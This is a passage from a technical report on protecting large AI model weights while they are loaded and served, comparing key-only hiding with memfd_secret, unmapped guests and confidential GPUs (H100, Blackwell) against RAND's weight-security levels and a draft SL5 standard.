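The confidential mode that encrypts staging buffers also blocks the host from accessing the weights in GPU memory. On an H100, the weights go in a protected region that takes up most of the memory, and a firewall on the card blocks the host from that region. A program running on the GPU cannot copy them out unencrypted either. Once the compute engines have used the protected region, the hardware stops them from accessing anything outside it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it first.

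Gu and colleagues tested the part of the firewall that covers the control registers. They read the whole 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time, with confidential mode off and then on:

| Result of each read | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 0.02% amounts to 1,042 locations. NVIDIA does not document what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these are dangerous. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain them.

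The host can also still observe some GPU activity, though this does not reveal the weights. The driver leaves parts of its messages to the GPU unencrypted, including queue positions and sequence numbers. The duration of a transfer can reveal its size, because large transfers take measurably longer. The host can also see when the GPU is wiping memory and can tamper with the signal that reports a finished wipe.

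The main gap in the evidence concerns the transfer of the weights to the card. CUDA handles this transfer in closed-source code, so Gu and colleagues could not confirm how it protects the data. They did see CUDA fetch encryption keys for the copy engines, as it would need to do to encrypt the weights in transit.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connections between GPUs. NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode for these cards encrypts only PCIe traffic, so someone who could tap NVLink could read weights passing between GPUs. Reading the memory chips directly would be much harder, because they are inside the GPU's package.

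NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* says they also encrypt their memory, but this was hard to test because no cloud provider offered the cards in confidential mode at the time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes weights as protected in GPU memory but does not say that the memory is encrypted. On the system it covers, the GPU releases its session keys only after both the guest and the GPU pass a remote check.

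Confidential mode treats the guest as trusted and gives it full control of the GPU. The firewall therefore does not stop an attacker who becomes root in the guest from reaching the weights through the driver or the process that loaded them.

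## Choosing what to hide on a weight-serving machine

An operator can hide as little as a 32-byte decryption key or as much as a whole virtual machine. This section compares the options on one server that loads the 140 GB model onto NVIDIA GPUs. In every design the operator keeps the checkpoint encrypted on disk. The loader fetches the key from a separate key service, decrypts the weights 64 MiB at a time and sends each piece to the GPU.

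### Hiding only the key

The loader keeps the key and its round keys in secret memory and decrypts each piece of the weights straight into the pinned staging buffer. The hidden data fits in one 4 KB page, so the default locked-memory limit is more than enough and TLB flushes hardly matter.

During the load, an attacker with a kernel read bug can read whichever piece is in the staging buffer. Once the loader wipes that buffer, no readable weights should remain in host memory. The main benefit is that the key is no longer in the direct map, where a leak of one byte a second would expose all 32 bytes in 32 seconds.

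This design works on current mainline kernels, but root can still debug the loader and take the key. The programmer also has to track down every copy of the key, which is difficult in some languages. *Memory Hardening*, by the password manager company Bitwarden, explains that JavaScript has no reliable way to wipe memory, so secrets often remain even after garbage collection. Python has a similar problem, so a loader written in Python should use a C or Rust component to handle the key.

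### Adding a hidden buffer

The loader could also decrypt each piece into secret memory before copying it to the staging buffer. A 64 MiB buffer has 16,384 pages and is eight times the default lock limit, so an administrator has to raise the limit. If each flush takes one microsecond, hiding the buffer takes about 16 milliseconds.

On an ordinary NVIDIA machine, every piece still passes through the staging buffer, so this is worth doing only if the loader also processes the weights, for example by converting 16-bit numbers to 8-bit ones.

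### Hiding the whole guest

Moving the server into a virtual machine whose memory the host kernel has removed from its direct map protects the weights from attacks through that map, but not from the guest kernel or the VMM.

The value of this design depends on who else uses the machine. A cloud provider may run different customers' virtual machines on the same host, but an AI company with its own servers may not. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that machines holding weights or their keys should not also run less secure applications or serve other organisations. An operator who follows that advice has already excluded the hostile tenants that the hiding patches are mainly meant to stop.

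The flag proposed by Roy and Kalyazin is not in the mainline kernel, and the ban on pinning would prevent the VMM from giving the guest a GPU. Renting from Amazon, which already unmaps some guests' memory, might be an alternative, but it is unclear whether Amazon does this for guests with GPUs.

### A confidential guest with a confidential GPU

Of the four designs, only this one protects the weights on the GPU from the host. Root on the host can still shut the server down but should not be able to read the model.

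A read bug in the guest's kernel remains a threat, so the loader should keep the key and the decrypted pieces in secret memory.

Operators can build this today with recent Intel or AMD server processors and NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a throughput loss of 4–8% on an H100, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. The 140 GB model does not fit on one 80 GB H100, and a group of H100s would exchange data over unencrypted NVLink. A Blackwell B200, with about 180 GB, can hold the whole model.

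The server is only part of the work. A white paper from Anthropic on design principles for confidential inference covers the inference service, a procedure for delivering the model, and an environment for building the protected software. The key service verifies that software is approved before releasing the key, so the operator must update its list of approved versions whenever the software changes.

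| Design | What is readable in host memory | Who can still get weights | Main costs | Possible today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide only the key | The current piece, in the staging buffer | An attacker with a fast enough kernel read bug; root; code in the kernel; a device the IOMMU does not block | A loader that decrypts and wipes | Yes |
| Hide the key and a buffer | The current piece, in the staging buffer | The same attackers | As above, plus a higher lock limit and an extra copying step | Yes, with little benefit on NVIDIA unless the loader processes the weights |
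| Unmap the guest from the host | The key and the current piece, from inside the guest or through the VMM | An attacker with a read bug in the guest's kernel; root on either side; code in the host's kernel; an unblocked device | Slower memory setup; a patched kernel | Not on a mainline kernel with an assigned GPU |
| Confidential guest and GPU | The key and the current piece, from inside the guest, unless the loader hides them | Root or kernel code in the guest; possibly someone with physical access | 4–8% of throughput on an H100; remote checks; harder debugging | Yes, on supported hardware |

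### Who uses memfd_secret

No AI laboratory or model-serving framework appears to have said that it uses memfd_secret. The projects that document their use of it use it to protect keys, passwords and similar secrets.

While locked, Bitwarden's Linux desktop app can keep the key for biometric unlocking in memfd_secret memory or in the kernel's key store, so that other processes cannot read it. Bitwarden does not try to defend against every memory attack by another program, but it wants to prevent anyone from unlocking a locked vault.

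Rust programmers can get secret memory through add-on libraries. The source code in docs.rs' *memsec 0.7.0* includes a function that allocates it. A smaller library, described in docs.rs' *sec-mem 0.1.1*, keeps a master key in secret memory and encrypts the program's other secrets in ordinary RAM. This is much like hiding only a checkpoint's decryption key.

Two other projects use secret memory more widely. According to Open Sesame's *Memory Protection*, the program keeps all its secret-carrying data types in secret memory, with inaccessible guard pages in each allocation. CloudTaser's *Memory Protection* describes a commercial product that fetches secrets from a vault and puts them in secret memory before starting the application that needs them.

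These projects handle failure differently. The memsec function returns no memory if it cannot create or map the secret file, so the program has to decide what to do. Open Sesame has a fallback, and CloudTaser falls back to ordinary locked memory, which is still in the direct map. That may be sensible for a product that must run on many customers' machines, but a weight loader should stop instead.

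Götte's remark in August 2026 that nobody was really using secret memory was therefore too strong. But none of these projects shows how secret memory behaves with gigabytes of data.

### What operators give up

A whole-machine crash dump can contain the key, so the operator has to filter such dumps or disable them. Bitwarden and CloudTaser also mark their processes undumpable, so Linux writes no core dump if they crash. A dump taken by the host contains a confidential guest's private memory only as ciphertext. The guest can write its own dump, but that file needs as much protection as the weights.

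**Debugging.** Secret memory blocks a debugger's normal reads, and marking a process undumpable can have side effects. Bitwarden leaves that setting out of its app's Snap package because, there, a bug in another desktop component makes the setting break the file picker. Intel's and AMD's confidential guests have a debug mode that lets the host read their memory, so the key service should refuse any guest running in that mode.

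**Hibernation.** An open secret file blocks it, but servers rarely hibernate.

**Live migration.** CRIU, a tool that saves a running process and restores it on another machine, reads memory with `vmsplice` or `process_vm_readv`, and both fail on secret pages. A VMM can still read a guest's hidden memory and send it to another machine, but it cannot copy a running GPU's state without support from the GPU's maker. An operator can usually start a second server and redirect requests to it, but that server must load the weights again.

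Within one machine, the kernel cannot move secret pages, and it currently cannot move guest_memfd pages either. Garg, in *[PATCH RFC v2 0/4] KVM*, proposed a flag in July 2026 that would let a VMM make guest_memfd pages movable. The Firecracker test instructions replace the flag that hides guest memory with the new one, so the test does not cover memory that is both hidden and movable.

An operator who needs a larger hidden buffer should raise the locked-memory limit only for the loader, because the limit also restricts how much of the direct map other programs can split.

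### What the guidance asks for

RAND defines five security levels for model weights. SL1 should stop amateurs, while SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Hiding only the key fits SL2, which requires encrypted weights and a key-management system that does not store keys in plaintext. RAND's rule against sharing machines is part of SL3.

At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing, and the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. Renting a confidential guest is not enough to meet its conditions:

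1. The protected environment has to resist physical attacks. GPUs did not do so in 2024, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that commercial products still exclude such attacks from their threat models.
2. The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the protected environment and stay there. The key service in the example breaks this rule because it keeps a copy outside.
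3. The environment may run only approved, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's responses. A general-purpose Linux guest with an administrator's shell does not qualify.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft standard, which would keep weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. The accelerator would have to cut off the host's access before decrypting them, and it would have to keep its keys in a secure component that the host cannot reach. All four designs fail this standard because the loader decrypts the weights on the main processor. If the hardware met the standard, host memory would contain no readable weights to hide.

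Current hardware does not meet the draft's requirement that the accelerator itself isolate memory and verify code. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on the main processor's protected environment for both. Current products also cannot prevent a compromised host from combining individually permitted GPU operations to leak the weights. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

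A reader commenting on the LWN article *Keeping secrets in memfd areas* (2020) believed that some ARM chips could give the graphics processor access to decrypted copy-protected video while keeping the main processor out. A GPU loading weights needs much the same arrangement.

RAND and the SL5 draft also call for limiting how fast data can leave the protected machines, which addresses theft from the GPU as well as from host memory. RAND's example limit at SL4 is 5% of the weights' size per year, enforced in hardware. For the 140 GB model, that is 7 GB a year, or about 222 bytes (roughly 55 tokens of English text) a second. A busy inference server produces far more, so this limit suits models that are very large compared with their output. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and how much they burden legitimate users.

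Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the methods used to make them. Those methods are spread across source code, documents and people's knowledge, so RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers them separately and identifies 44 ways to steal them.

Most operators have more basic work to finish first. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND generally advises completing one level before investing in the next, so encrypting every checkpoint and tracking every copy should come before hiding a buffer from the kernel.

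### Whether partial hiding is worth the trouble

The case for partial hiding is that it adds little overhead and stops some realistic attacks. It can keep the key from an attacker who has only a read bug, and reduce the weights exposed in host memory from a full copy to 0.05% at a time. RAND doubts that a thief could use even 1% of a model's weights, but warns that this could change and that a quarter of the weights of some models might be dangerous. An attacker who reads the staging buffer quickly, or over many loads, could collect that much.

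One objection is the extra code required. The loader has to handle decryption, wiping and failures correctly, and bugs in secret memory itself have crashed the kernel. RAND advises organisations with modest security programmes to use standard authentication systems unmodified, because custom ones are more likely to add vulnerabilities than remove them. The same concern applies to a custom loader, especially if its programmers write their own encryption code.

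Secret memory would also not count as one of the independent security layers that RAND requires from SL3 upwards. Each layer must hold even if all the others fail, but an attacker who controls the kernel can map a secret page again.

The strongest argument against partial hiding is that the full weights stay readable on an ordinary GPU for as long as the server runs. Root can read them there, so hiding host memory from root achieves little. But an attacker limited to a kernel read bug can read GPU memory only where the kernel has a mapping to it, which may cover a small part of the model. A forgotten copy in the page cache contains the whole model, so removing host copies helps substantially against this attacker even though the GPU copy remains.

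How long the benefit lasts depends partly on the attackers' skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. If so, more of them will manage the extra steps that Bottomley thought would defeat most attackers.
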